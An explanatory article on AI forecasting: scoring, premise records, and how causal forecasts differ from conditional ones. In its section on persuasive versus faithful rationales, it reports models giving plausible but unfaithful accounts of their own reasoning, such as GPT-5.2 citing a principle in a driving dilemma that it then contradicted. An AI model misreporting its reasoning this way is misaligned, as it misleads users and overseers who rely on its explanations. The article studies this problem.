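# Training AI forecasters to state the causal assumptions behind their predictions

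## What a language-model forecast is and what it means to explain one

A language-model forecaster is a program, built on a model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, that takes a question about the future and returns a probability. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best of these programs were likely as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Most forecasters also write out reasons. Someone who reads that there is a 58% chance of an interest-rate cut, followed by three paragraphs on inflation, will tend to assume that the reasoning in those paragraphs produced the 58%. Sometimes it did, but sometimes the program reached the number another way and the paragraphs are only a plausible explanation. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to make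 a forecaster write down the assumptions behind a prediction, especially those about what causes what, and to check that the prediction depends on them.

### From question to probability

A forecasting question needs a resolution rule, a text that fixes what counts as yes, which source decides, and the deadline. Suppose a central bank meets on 18 March, and the question is "Will the bank cut its policy rate at its March meeting?" The rule might be that the answer is yes if the bank's statement of 18 March announces a lower rate than the one in force the day before. An emergency cut on 10 March then wouldn't count, although most people would say the bank had cut in March. Rules in actual use are similarly strict. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models discover information, counts only events inside a stated window of dates and marks a question as unresolvable when the evidence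 is merely indirect.

The forecaster then researches the question. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each forecaster the question, the resolution criteria, a date to treat as today, and three tools: a search over 18.8 million dated news articles, a way to read an article in full, and a way to run code. In this setting, Claude Opus 4.8 made about 23 tool calls per forecast and GPT-5.6 Sol about 137. The model chooses its own searches in each rollout (one complete run on a question), so it can read quite different things in two rollouts with the same date. The prompt for runs without tools instructs the model to settle what resolves the question, start from how often such events happen, move away from that rate only as far as the evidence justifies, consider what would have to be true for the forecast to be wrong, and then commit to a number.

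A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards its answer, and its rationale is the set of reasons it gives the user. The rationale can be the same text as the chain of thought, a summary of it, or something largely unrelated. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) prompts the model to reason before giving its final answer, while the output template in *Hindcast* (2026) puts the probability first and a field for brief reasoning last. Because language models write text in order, the reasoning in that field cannot have produced the probability. At most, it restates work from an earlier chain of thought. Reasoning written before the forecast can influence it, but does not necessarily do so. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where removing a news article changed the forecast but not the reasoning.

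Larger systems add stages after the reasoning ends. In *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), several agents research the question separately, a supervisor agent runs further searches on the points where they disagree, and a formula then pushes the result away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. The formula, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1−p)) by a constant. With a constant of √3, the value used in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a raw 70% becomes 81%, and the extra eleven points come from the formula rather than from any agent's reasoning. Alur and colleagues found the correction essential to their accuracy, while in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* it made the scores slightly worse. In either case, a full explanation of the published number has to include the formula.

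### Scoring the number

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. The 58% forecast scores (0.58 − 1)² = 0.176 if the bank cuts and 0.58² = 0.336 if it holds. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best average score by reporting their honest probability. If the true chance is 58%, reporting 58% scores 0.244 on average, while inflating it to 70% scores 0.258.

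Scores from different papers can't always be compared directly. Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors over every possible outcome, which makes the score on a yes-or-no question twice what it would be on the ordinary scale. Their best model scored 0.546, which would be very poor on the ordinary scale, but prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, scored 0.498 on the same scale as the model.

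Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 58% chance, about 58 of them will happen. The forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues studied was much too confident at the top of its range. Answers it gave with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those it gave with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time.

A forecast can be well calibrated and still nearly useless. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns each of the 100 cardinals entering a conclave a 1% chance of becoming pope. Exactly one does, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed rival gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five wins, which is 20% against a stated 10%, so the rival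 looks worse calibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the rival ahead, but only narrowly, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

### The same 58% twice

A premise is a claim about the world that a forecast is said to rest on. Suppose someone expects Anna to be late for work because her train is cancelled. One premise is that the train is cancelled. This is an event premise, a claim that something will happen or is the case, and anyone can check it later. Another is that a cancelled train makes Anna late. This is a structural premise, a claim about how one thing causes another, which is easy to leave unstated and harder to check. If Anna has a car, she can still get to work on time when the train is cancelled.

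Now put two forecasters on the central bank. The inflation forecaster holds that the bank cuts because inflation has fallen. It gives a 60% chance that the inflation figure due on 12 March comes in below 2.5%, an 80% chance of a cut if it does, and 25% if it doesn't:

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.58

The jobs forecaster holds that the bank cuts to protect employment and looks past any single inflation figure. It gives a 70% chance that the next report shows unemployment rising, a 70% chance of a cut if so, and 30% if not:

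0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.58

The two forecasters cannot both be right about what moves the bank, but a user who sees only their numbers would think they agree. When inflation comes in at 2.9%, the inflation forecaster drops to 25% and the jobs forecaster stays at 58%. Anyone who had planned around their agreement at 58% now has to work out quickly which account of the bank to trust.

Real forecasts can also match when the forecasters' wider expectations differ. Before the Federal Reserve's July 2026 meeting, Cooper's *Fed Preview* (2026) counted 29 analyst previews that all forecast no change in rates, though the same analysts' views of the following year and a half were diverging. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that two AI forecasters, Mantic and FutureSearch, each predicted that experts would rate American democracy 56 out of 100 at year-end. Their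 matching predictions don't show whether they expect the same events before then.

Reasons are useful even before any news arrives, because a third party can use them to work out how to combine forecasts. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models each person's belief as a sum of pieces of information, some shared with others and some not. A probability gives only the total. Suppose a reader starts at 50% and hears 58% from two people. If both relied on the same article, the reader should move only to 58%. If each has separate evidence of that strength, the odds multiply and the reader should move to about 66%. The reader can't distinguish these cases from the two probabilities alone, but can do so from rationales if they describe the evidence people actually used.

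### Persuasive, true, faithful, useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A faithful rationale therefore reports what produced the forecast, whether or not it is convincing or correct. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that some researchers also call a text faithful when it agrees with its source documents, which is a different property. A rationale can be plausible, faithful, true about the world, or useful for predicting what the forecaster would say in another case, and it can have any one of these four properties without the others.

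A rationale that is only persuasive describes cooling wages and a governor who has hinted at lower rates, in the tone of a good research note. But wages are accelerating and the governor has given no such hint. The 58% is a betting market's price from the search results, so a reader who expects the forecast to move with the next wage figure will be wrong.

The explanation "The rate committee has nine members" is true, but it persuades nobody that a rate cut is coming, had no effect on the forecast, and doesn't help anyone predict the next one.

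A rationale can be faithful and nothing else. For example, a rollout might open a garbled web page, mistake four of the bank's recent holds for cuts, and write that four cuts in six meetings make another one likely. That rationale is faithful because this reasoning produced the 58%, but anyone who follows the bank will immediately dismiss it. Knowing about the page also hardly helps to predict other rollouts, because they never open it.

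A rationale can help a reader predict a forecaster's answers even if it is wrong about both the economy and the forecaster's computation. "Press conferences make central banks cut" is bad economics, and press conferences played no part in the computation. But this bank holds them only at meetings where it publishes new inflation projections, and the forecaster's answers depend on those projections. A reader who follows the press-conference rule will therefore predict the answers rather well.

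Of these, the plausible but unfaithful explanation does the most damage, because it gives readers no reason to check it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* says it may be the worst case when an explanation has legal consequences. Training may also favour such explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the suspicion that training on human approval works against faithful self-explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a driving dilemma. GPT-5.2 chose to carry straight on, killing four men, when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve, contradicting that principle.

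Mayne and colleagues treat faithfulness and usefulness as closely tied, because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They measure the net share of an observer's wrong predictions that an explanation corrects. Across 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. But explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer scored only two to four percentage points lower. Much of an explanation's usefulness therefore requires no inside knowledge of the model, so usefulness is decent evidence of faithfulness but not proof of it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which covers odd behaviour on open-ended prompts, also found that models trained to explain themselves gave specific, confident accounts that helped weak observers but misled strong ones.

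No one can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating these proxies as an open problem.

### When the record is enough

When questions resolve quickly and come up often, a forecaster with a good record mostly doesn't need to give reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a new system a preliminary ranking once 225 of its automatically generated questions have resolved, typically about ten days after submission. If a forecaster gave 58% to 225 independent questions, luck would typically shift the share that came true by only about three percentage points. Within two weeks, a user would therefore know roughly how often events the forecaster puts at 58% happen. A shop that orders stock every morning using such forecasts loses little by ignoring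 the rationales. It may even gain, because a persuasive rationale that doesn't reflect how the forecast was made can lead people to change a good forecast.

Good scores on many questions are weaker evidence of skill when the questions are not independent. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 facing a batch of questions about American politics in 2025, most of which depend on the coming presidential election. If the forecaster assumes one winner, it has about an even chance of an excellent record. Hundreds of good scores would then come from one lucky guess. A list of its premises would reveal this by showing the assumed winner as an event premise held at 100%.

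Long-range forecasts can't yet be checked against outcomes. Some of the ForecastBench questions that Alur and colleagues used resolve as late as the end of 2050. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) reports the reasons three AI systems gave alongside their probabilities, including for forecasts about American politics in 2027 and 2028. For now, readers have to judge those forecasts mostly by the reasons. Models can also be backtested, which means posing old questions as if the answers were still unknown, but a model may recall the outcome from its training data. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) focuses on this problem. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. For example, a model can infer from being backtested in 2025 that Queen Elizabeth did not live to 100, because the question must already have been resolved and she would have turned 100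 only in 2026.

One-off decisions pose a different problem. A firm decides only once whether to refinance before the March meeting, and the forecast's single score, 0.176 or 0.336, arrives too late to help and is compatible with almost any view of the forecaster. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) calls the probability of an event that occurs only once fundamentally unknowable. It adds that this probability can be contested, because when two models disagree substantially, data on comparable cases can show that at least one is wrong and improve it. The firm has no such data for the March meeting, but it can still contest the forecast's premises, such as the claim that inflation is likely to come in below 2.5%.

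Finally, a track record describes a forecaster's performance under the conditions in which it was earned. The model that Sarfati and colleagues tested had an average gap of about 9 points between stated confidence and actual success on its usual questions, and about 18 on a set drawn from Al Jazeera. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration under changed conditions among the field's open problems. Suppose the invented bank has cut rates whenever inflation fell for ten years, and the inflation forecaster has an excellent record as a result. In February parliament orders the bank to put employment first. The forecaster's past scores stay the same, but a user who has the structural premise in writing, "the bank cuts because inflation has fallen", can compare it with the new law and lower their confidence in the forecast before the first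 miss.

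## Writing down the premises behind a forecast

Suppose the invented central bank leaves its rate unchanged in March, and in mid-May a user asks whether it will cut by 30 June. The bank has one meeting left before the deadline, on 18 June, and the statistics office publishes May's inflation figure on 10 June. The inflation forecaster again gives a 58% chance of a cut. The user can then ask for a premise record, a fixed-format list of the claims behind a forecast. It gives the probability of each claim and what the forecast would be if the claim held or failed.

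### One premise, worked through

The first entry, premise A, is "The statistics office will publish an inflation figure for May below 3%." As in March, the forecaster gives A a probability of 0.60 and puts the chance of a cut at 0.80 if A holds and 0.25 if A fails. These figures again give a 58% chance of a cut.

The stated swing is the gap between the two conditional figures, 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. If no other news has come in by 10 June, the forecast should move to 80% or 25% that day. A forecaster that stays at 58% has contradicted its own record.

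An ordinary paragraph of reasons would probably mention only falling inflation. The reader wouldn't know whether a figure of 3.2% should lower the forecast to 50% or to 5%, so the record must include the forecast if the premise fails. It must also include the probability of A, because conditional forecasts of 0.80 and 0.25 are compatible with any overall forecast between them. The wording names the month, the publisher and the threshold so that two people who look at the published figure will agree on whether A held.

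The last two fields are the evidence for A and what would overturn it. Suppose April's figure was 3.1% and most analysts expect 2.8% for May. A jump in fuel prices in late May would undermine that expectation. If that happens, a user who has both fields can lower the 0.60 two weeks before the figure comes out, without running the forecaster again.

### The premise with no swing

Premise A explains the 58% only if the bank responds to inflation. That is the structural premise behind the swing, and it belongs in the record too, along with some duller claims that forecasters tend to take for granted. A fuller record might look like this:

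| Kind of premise | Statement | Probability | Forecast if it holds | Forecast if it fails | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | May inflation comes in below 3% (A) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.25 | A jump in fuel prices in late May |
| Causal link | The bank responds to inflation | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.58 | Minutes showing that members vote on other grounds |
| Base rate | The bank cut at 21 of 40 meetings in earlier periods of falling rates | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | The bank's own list of past decisions |
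| Nothing changes | No financial crisis breaks out before the meeting | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.95 | The failure of a large lender |
| Reading of the resolution rule | A cut announced in June counts even if it takes effect in July | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.02 | A ruling from whoever resolves the question |

Each row gives back 58% on its own, apart from rounding. The rows overlap, so nobody should add up their swings.

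The causal link has a swing of zero, but the swing on A depends on it. Suppose the forecaster thinks that a bank with no interest in inflation would still have a 58% chance of cutting, to help the housing market. Learning that the bank ignores inflation would then leave today's forecast unchanged, but it would remove the 55-point swing on A, because the forecast would stay at 58% whatever the statistics office published. A program that kept only the premises with the largest swings would therefore discard the causal link. For a structural premise, the record should also say how the other entries change if it fails. Here, A's 0.80 and 0.25 would both become 0.58. Some systems go further and have agents draw causal graphs of such links.

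The base rate is mostly a fact about the past, so someone can check it today. The forecaster took the count from a newspaper article, which is why the figure is 0.90. The crisis premise is so close to certain that most people wouldn't think to write it down, but the forecast is 38 points higher if the premise is false than if it is true.

The last row covers the exact terms of the question. The bank announces its decision on 18 June, but a new rate takes effect on 1 July. If the question counts only rates in force by 30 June, a forecaster who understands the bank well could still get the answer wrong by missing this detail. In that case, only an emergency cut that took effect immediately would count, so the forecast falls to 2%.

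### A running summary of evidence

Existing formats cover parts of such a record. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which rewrites a short summary, called the belief state, at every step of its research. The belief state contains a probability, a confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The model also records why its belief changed. It submits a forecast after at most ten steps, and the system averages the forecasts from five independent runs.

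One of Murphy's questions was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. One run began at 50% and fell to 5% after a search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% when the model found President Trump's executive order and learnt that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed there through several inconclusive searches. The model then submitted 28%, reasoning that the site uses static map images, which take years to update. The site didn't display the name by the deadline. The five runs averaged 57%, and only this one identified the static maps as a reason for delay.

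That belief state shows readers the premise that mattered, which the 57% average does not. But the format has no field for the probability that the maps are static, or for the forecast if they aren't. The earlier 65% is a poor substitute for that forecast because, according to Murphy, the model made the final drop without a new search result, by combining two concerns it already had as it prepared its answer.

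Keeping a belief state also improved accuracy for some models. Murphy scores forecasts on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score. Higher is better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% gets 50. On 400 questions from ForecastBench, removing the belief state from a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered the index from 69.4 to 66.4, while removing web search lowered it by 4.6 points. The belief state added about two points with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash and nothing with GPT-5.4. It may therefore work mainly as a notepad for models that lose track of what they have read.

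Murphy also tried a stricter method. For each batch of search results, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the answer were yes, and again if it were no, and a program combined the ratings using Bayes' rule. On 80 questions the best version scored 65.7, against 70.4 for the ordinary belief state, and it reached that score only after the program reduced the weight of every batch to about a third. When Murphy asked directly for a single number for the strength of the evidence, the answers were inflated and often pointed in the wrong direction. A model may therefore name the right evidence but be bad at estimating how much it counts, which is a reason to be wary of the numbers in a premise record.

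Neither version includes a condition for when a claim goes out of date. *TRW* (2026), a proposed format for predictions about things such as routes, docks and schedules, gives each claim a refresh condition alongside its value, time horizon, uncertainty and evidence. It also separates the verdict on a claim from the user's decision about how to act on it. For example, the firm with a loan to refinance could accept the 58% and still wait for the inflation figure.

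### Branching timelines

In *WorldFork*, Wen and Gui present a system of the same name as a way to expose hidden assumptions. Instead of listing premises, the system simulates several futures. It turns a description of an event into timelines with actors and constraints, and splits a timeline when events could go either way. Each branch carries a share of the probability, called path mass. WorldFork's *Runtime Walkthrough* distinguishes path mass from the endpoint ledger, which tracks whether the answer within a timeline is yes, no or unresolved.

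For the central bank, the first split would put 0.60 of the path mass on low May inflation and 0.40 on high. The low-inflation branch would split again into 0.48 for a cut and 0.12 for no cut, and the high-inflation branch into 0.10 for a cut and 0.30 for no cut. The total probability of a cut would be 0.58. A reader can recover the conditional forecasts by division. For example, the probability of a cut given low inflation is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80. The tree does not explicitly include the claim that the bank responds to inflation, so a reviewer has to infer it from the simulated committee's choices.

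Wen and Gui tested WorldFork on 24 past events, with details masked to make the model less likely to recall the outcomes. Branching lowered the Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214 and did better on 17 of the 24 events. The starting score was poor, since answering 50% every time scores 0.25. An equal blend of branching and a model's direct forecast did slightly better, at 0.205. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 17 to 7 about 6% of the time. Wen and Gui also say in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks* that they explored several comparisons, which makes a lucky result more likely, and they call the numbers descriptive. The test gives little reason to choose WorldFork for its accuracy, though a reviewer may still want its timelines.

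### Assumptions in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies faced the same problem with human analysts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American agencies, addresses it in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Under the directive, analysts should state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain what follows if the assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change their judgement.

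That is most of a premise record, without the numbers. The directive lets analysts express probability in words, and "likely" covers 55% to 80%. A forecast could rise from 58% to 78% on good inflation news and still be "likely", so a reader who saw only the words would think the news had made no difference.

Analysts also use a key assumptions check, in which they write out and question the assumptions that guide their reading of the evidence. It is one of the structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods like those taught in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*. American agencies adopted these techniques more widely after their failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, but did little to find out whether they work. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found only a few relevant studies, with mixed results.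 Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in the first of two experiments but had little effect in the second. Another experiment tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts look for evidence against each of several explanations. The technique reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional background in intelligence. Two experiments by Philip Tetlock found that developing scenarios made predictions less accurate.

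None of these experiments tested the key assumptions check on its own. In a review published by RAND, Artner and colleagues examined a small sample of intelligence publications and found that those using structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes. According to RAND's summary, however, some of them left key assumptions unclear. Dhami et al. (2019) randomly assigned fifty analysts to use or not use the analysis of competing hypotheses, but still described the evidence on such techniques as scarce. The main reason to write assumptions down is therefore that readers can use them, and it would be a mistake to expect better forecasts as well.

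### What asking for reasons does to accuracy

The evidence for language models is more direct. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, using 100 forecasting questions. The control prompt asked only for a probability. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the Brier score (lower is better) by 0.011, and asking for pros and cons lowered it by 0.009, but neither effect was distinguishable from chance in the main analysis. Prompts about base rates did about as well or slightly better, and their effects were statistically significant under a simpler test. Telling the model to start from a prior probability and do Bayesian updates clearly reduced accuracy, raising the score by 0.030.

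A second experiment added longer prompts and two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. One of the prompts, written by superforecasters, asks for something close to a premise record. The model restates the question as a claim, gives its odds, and thinks of two or three other statements that would make the claim more or less likely if they were true. It then gives new odds for each case and settles on a final answer. This was the only prompt in the experiment that significantly reduced accuracy in the main analysis, raising the Brier score by 0.023. In the simpler analysis, the effect was smaller and was not significant after correction for the number of prompts tested.

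The prompt may have done harm because it asks the model what it would think if each statement were true, but not how likely the statement is or what it would think if the statement were false. In the central bank example, the model would write 80% next to premise A and nothing that would lower the forecast towards 58%. Forecasts under this prompt averaged 50%, while the averages for individual models across all the prompts ran from 41.5% to 44.8%, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The models also date from 2024, and a current one may handle the same instructions better.

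Anyone who asks a forecaster to record its premises has to decide whether it should do so before or after making the forecast. Writing the premises first can change the forecast, possibly for the worse. Premises written afterwards can't affect the forecast's accuracy, but they can at most restate reasoning the forecaster has already done. A developer can try both orders on the same questions and compare the Brier scores once the answers are known.

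### Premises that are no use

A forecaster can fill in every field and still produce a worthless record if the premises are too vague to check. Suppose premise A is written as "inflation continues to moderate" and the figure goes from 3.1% to 3.0%. One reader will say that the premise held and another that inflation has stalled. ODNI asks analysts to be clear about the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome so that someone can later judge whether they were right, and premises should be just as clear. If premise A is "inflation is below 3%", a figure of exactly 3.0% means that it failed.

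Other premises restate the conclusion. One example is "Most members of the rate committee will vote to cut on 18 June", with a probability of 0.58. The forecast is essentially 1 if this premise holds and essentially 0 if it fails. The arithmetic works and the stated swing is as large as possible, but the user learns nothing about why the bank might cut. The superforecasters' prompt rules out statements that determine the answer or are logically equivalent to it. That excludes the committee vote, but perhaps not "The governor will signal a cut in the week before the meeting", which is nearly the same event a few days earlier. A premise is suspect if someone with no view about the economy could have written it.

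Some records are too long for anyone to read. WorldFork's documentation lists seventeen kinds of material that the system must produce before a simulation starts, including actors' traits, emotional baselines and communication channels. This material may help an engineer trace an error, but a finance director won't find premise A in it. Long lists also make it hard to see how premises combine. Ten premises that can each hold or fail make 1,024 possible combinations, and a record that covers the premises one at a time describes almost none of these combinations.

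The easiest way to make a list too long is to add "nothing changes" premises, because a forecaster could name any number of wars, resignations and bank failures that might not happen by 18 June. One entry can cover them all: "No shock forces the bank to act before its meeting." The forecaster can then keep separate entries for premises that have a real chance of failing and for premises that other entries depend on, such as the bank's response to inflation.

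## Telling causes from correlations in conditional forecasts

A reader of a premise record can easily take a premise's stated swing as its causal effect. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives a case where this would be a serious mistake. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, asked Claude Opus 5 how likely it was that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than a billion dollars of damage. The model gave 62% if the United States passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most advanced AI models, and 8% if it did not.

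A policymaker who saw only those figures would probably conclude that a pause makes a disaster about eight times as likely. But the model's rationale put the chance of the law at 1.5%, since neither the administration nor Congress wanted anything like it, and described a future with the law as "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock" that would lead to both the law and the damage.

The 62% is reasonable as a conditional forecast. Someone who returns from a long expedition and hears that Congress has passed a pause should suspect that something terrible has happened. The policymaker's situation is different, because backing a law doesn't cause a shock. FutureSearch therefore blames the question rather than the forecaster.

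### Seeing the law and passing the law

A conditional forecast, written P(Y|X), is the probability of Y among the worlds in which X happens. A causal forecast, written P(Y|do(X)), is the probability of Y if someone intervened to make X happen and left everything before it unchanged. The do-notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on making decisions by prediction market, also distinguishes between observing an event and causing it.

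An invented version of the pause case shows how far apart the two forecasts can be. Suppose a forecaster holds these views:

| | Probability | Law passes | Disaster with the law | Disaster without the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 5% | 20% | 80% | 85% |
| No shock | 95% | 0.5% | 3% | 4% |

The law helps a little in both rows. Its overall probability is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.01475, or about 1.5%. Of that, 0.01 comes from the shock row, so 68% of the worlds with the law have had a shock. Among worlds without the law, only 4% have. The conditional forecasts are therefore:

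P(disaster | law) = 0.68 × 0.80 + 0.32 × 0.03 ≈ 0.55

P(disaster | no law) = 0.04 × 0.85 + 0.96 × 0.04 ≈ 0.07

For the causal forecasts, the shock keeps its original 5% whether or not the law passes, because passing a law can't change what came before it. The back-door formula expresses this. For each value z of the common cause, it multiplies the probability of z by the probability of the outcome given x and z, and adds up the results:

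P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z) × P(y | x, z)

P(disaster | do(law)) = 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.03 ≈ 0.069

P(disaster | do(no law)) = 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.04 ≈ 0.081

The law looks 48 points worse than no law in the conditional forecasts and about one point better in the causal forecasts. Both pairs of forecasts come from the same table, and the forecaster made no error in either.

A common cause can also hide a real effect. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for its conditional forecasts, tells users that the condition doesn't bear on the outcome if the two figures are nearly identical, which isn't always right. Suppose the law cut the risk after a shock from 85% to 9%. Both conditional forecasts would then be about 7%, but the causal forecasts would be 3.3% with the law and 8.1% without it.

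### What has to be true for the formula to work

The formula gives the right answer only if the table includes every common cause of the law and the disaster. A reader can't tell from the probabilities whether one is missing. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous writer Dynomight discusses a 2022 market that put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. The obvious explanation for the gap is that enforcing the zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian planes. But a declaration might instead reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to send tanks as well. Dynomight thinks the obvious explanation is probably right, but the prices are consistent with either one.

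The disaster must also not cause the law. In FutureSearch's question, the billion-dollar event could come first and prompt Congress to pass the law. Dynomight suggests using timing to rule this out. For example, to learn whether a company should fire its chief executive, people can bet on the share price two years from now given a dismissal in the next month. For the pause, the forecaster could count only events after the law takes effect. This timing doesn't rule out common causes. If a new owner hates the chief executive and also plans to wreck the company, a dismissal will still predict a low share price.

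The forecaster also should not adjust for anything that the law itself changes. If a pause works by stopping large training runs, a forecaster who compares only futures in which those runs stopped, with or without a law, will miss most of the pause's benefit.

Even the right common cause can be defined too coarsely. Suppose a fifth of shocks are severe, and the law passes after 60% of severe shocks and 10% of mild ones. Suppose also that the law lowers the risk of disaster by ten points in each case, from 94% to 84% after a severe shock and from 84% to 74% after a mild one. These numbers average out to the shock row in the table, where the law appears to lower the risk by only five points because it passes more often after severe shocks.

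Finally, the causal forecast depends heavily on a rare case. The formula gives a 95% weight to the 3% risk with the law and no shock, but the forecaster thinks there is less than a half percent chance that the law will pass without a shock. If the risk in that case were 5% instead of 3%, the causal forecast with the law would rise from 6.9% to 8.8%, and the law would appear harmful. The conditional forecast would rise only from 55% to 56%. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record on conditional questions and still be badly wrong about the causal forecast, which matters most to the policymaker.

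### What to add to the premise record

The central bank's premise A, that May inflation comes in below 3%, raises the same problem. The record gives an 80% chance of a June rate cut if A holds and 25% if it fails. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that consumer spending is weak. Weak spending holds down May's figure, and it also lowers the inflation that the bank expects next year, which the bank cares about too. The forecaster's views might be:

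| | Probability | A holds | Cut if A holds | Cut if A fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak spending | 50% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Strong spending | 50% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

This table reproduces the record's 60%, 80% and 25%. But by the back-door formula, the chance of a cut is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70 if an outside intervention brings the figure below 3%, and 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40 if one keeps it above. The causal effect is 30 points, just over half of the 55-point difference between the stated 80% and 25%.

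The firm with a loan to refinance should use 80% and 25%, because it can't influence the inflation figure. A finance minister who hopes to bring about a rate cut by lowering fuel duty to push inflation below 3% should start from 70% and 40%. Even those may be wrong for this policy, because lower fuel duty leaves households with more to spend, and the bank may ignore an inflation figure that it knows is the result of a tax change.

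A record should therefore label each pair of figures as conditional or causal and list the common causes the forecaster considered, with their probabilities. For causal figures, it should also describe the action and state which reactions to it count as part of its effect. FutureSearch found that even a donation has no single causal forecast, because a donor may or may not want to include money that other funders add later. With these details, a critic can object to a particular omission, such as the missing split between severe and mild shocks.

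### Getting a causal forecast

One remedy is to add more variables to the conditional forecast. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute see a causal forecast as essentially a combination of conditional ones. Each added variable multiplies the number of branches to forecast, which soon becomes too large for people but remains practical for a language model. A program can then calculate the causal forecast from the model's probabilities, provided they are consistent with one another. Alexander writes that at least one company is already trying something similar, but that no studies show how well it works.

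Dynomight dislikes this approach because the forecaster has to include every variable upstream of both the action and the outcome and none that are downstream, which is "usually hard and sometimes literally impossible". Extra branches also don't help if the forecaster has left out the variable that matters, and many of them will be as rare as the one with the law but no shock. But a reader can at least inspect the list of variables and see what is missing.

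FutureSearch uses a less formal method for what it calls decision forecasts. The user supplies an outcome and a set of options, such as giving a charity $0, $100 or $1,000. FutureSearch prompts the forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. Everyone else may react to the decision, so the forecaster should include effects such as follow-on funding. The prompt contains no causal graph or list of variables to control for.

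According to FutureSearch, this works only under four conditions:

- One particular person decides. With a committee, the forecaster starts to reason about the politics that would lead to each decision.
- The decision-maker supplies the context.
- The decision is soon. Otherwise the forecaster has to guess how the world will change before it.
- The decision is hard to undo. A law that fails this month might pass the next, so "no law" can turn into "a slightly later law".

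FutureSearch says that its approach is based on practice rather than theory, but the back-door formula suggests why it could work. A forecaster learns something new from a decision only if the decision depends on facts that the forecaster doesn't have. An outsider who hears that the firm has rushed to refinance may suspect a cash shortage. A forecaster that already has the firm's accounts and its reasons for refinancing learns much less from the decision, so the conditional and causal forecasts move closer together. Grantmaking fits the four conditions well, since a funder decides soon, already has the application and can't easily get the money back. FutureSearch notes that it didn't fix the pause example, which doesn't fit them well.

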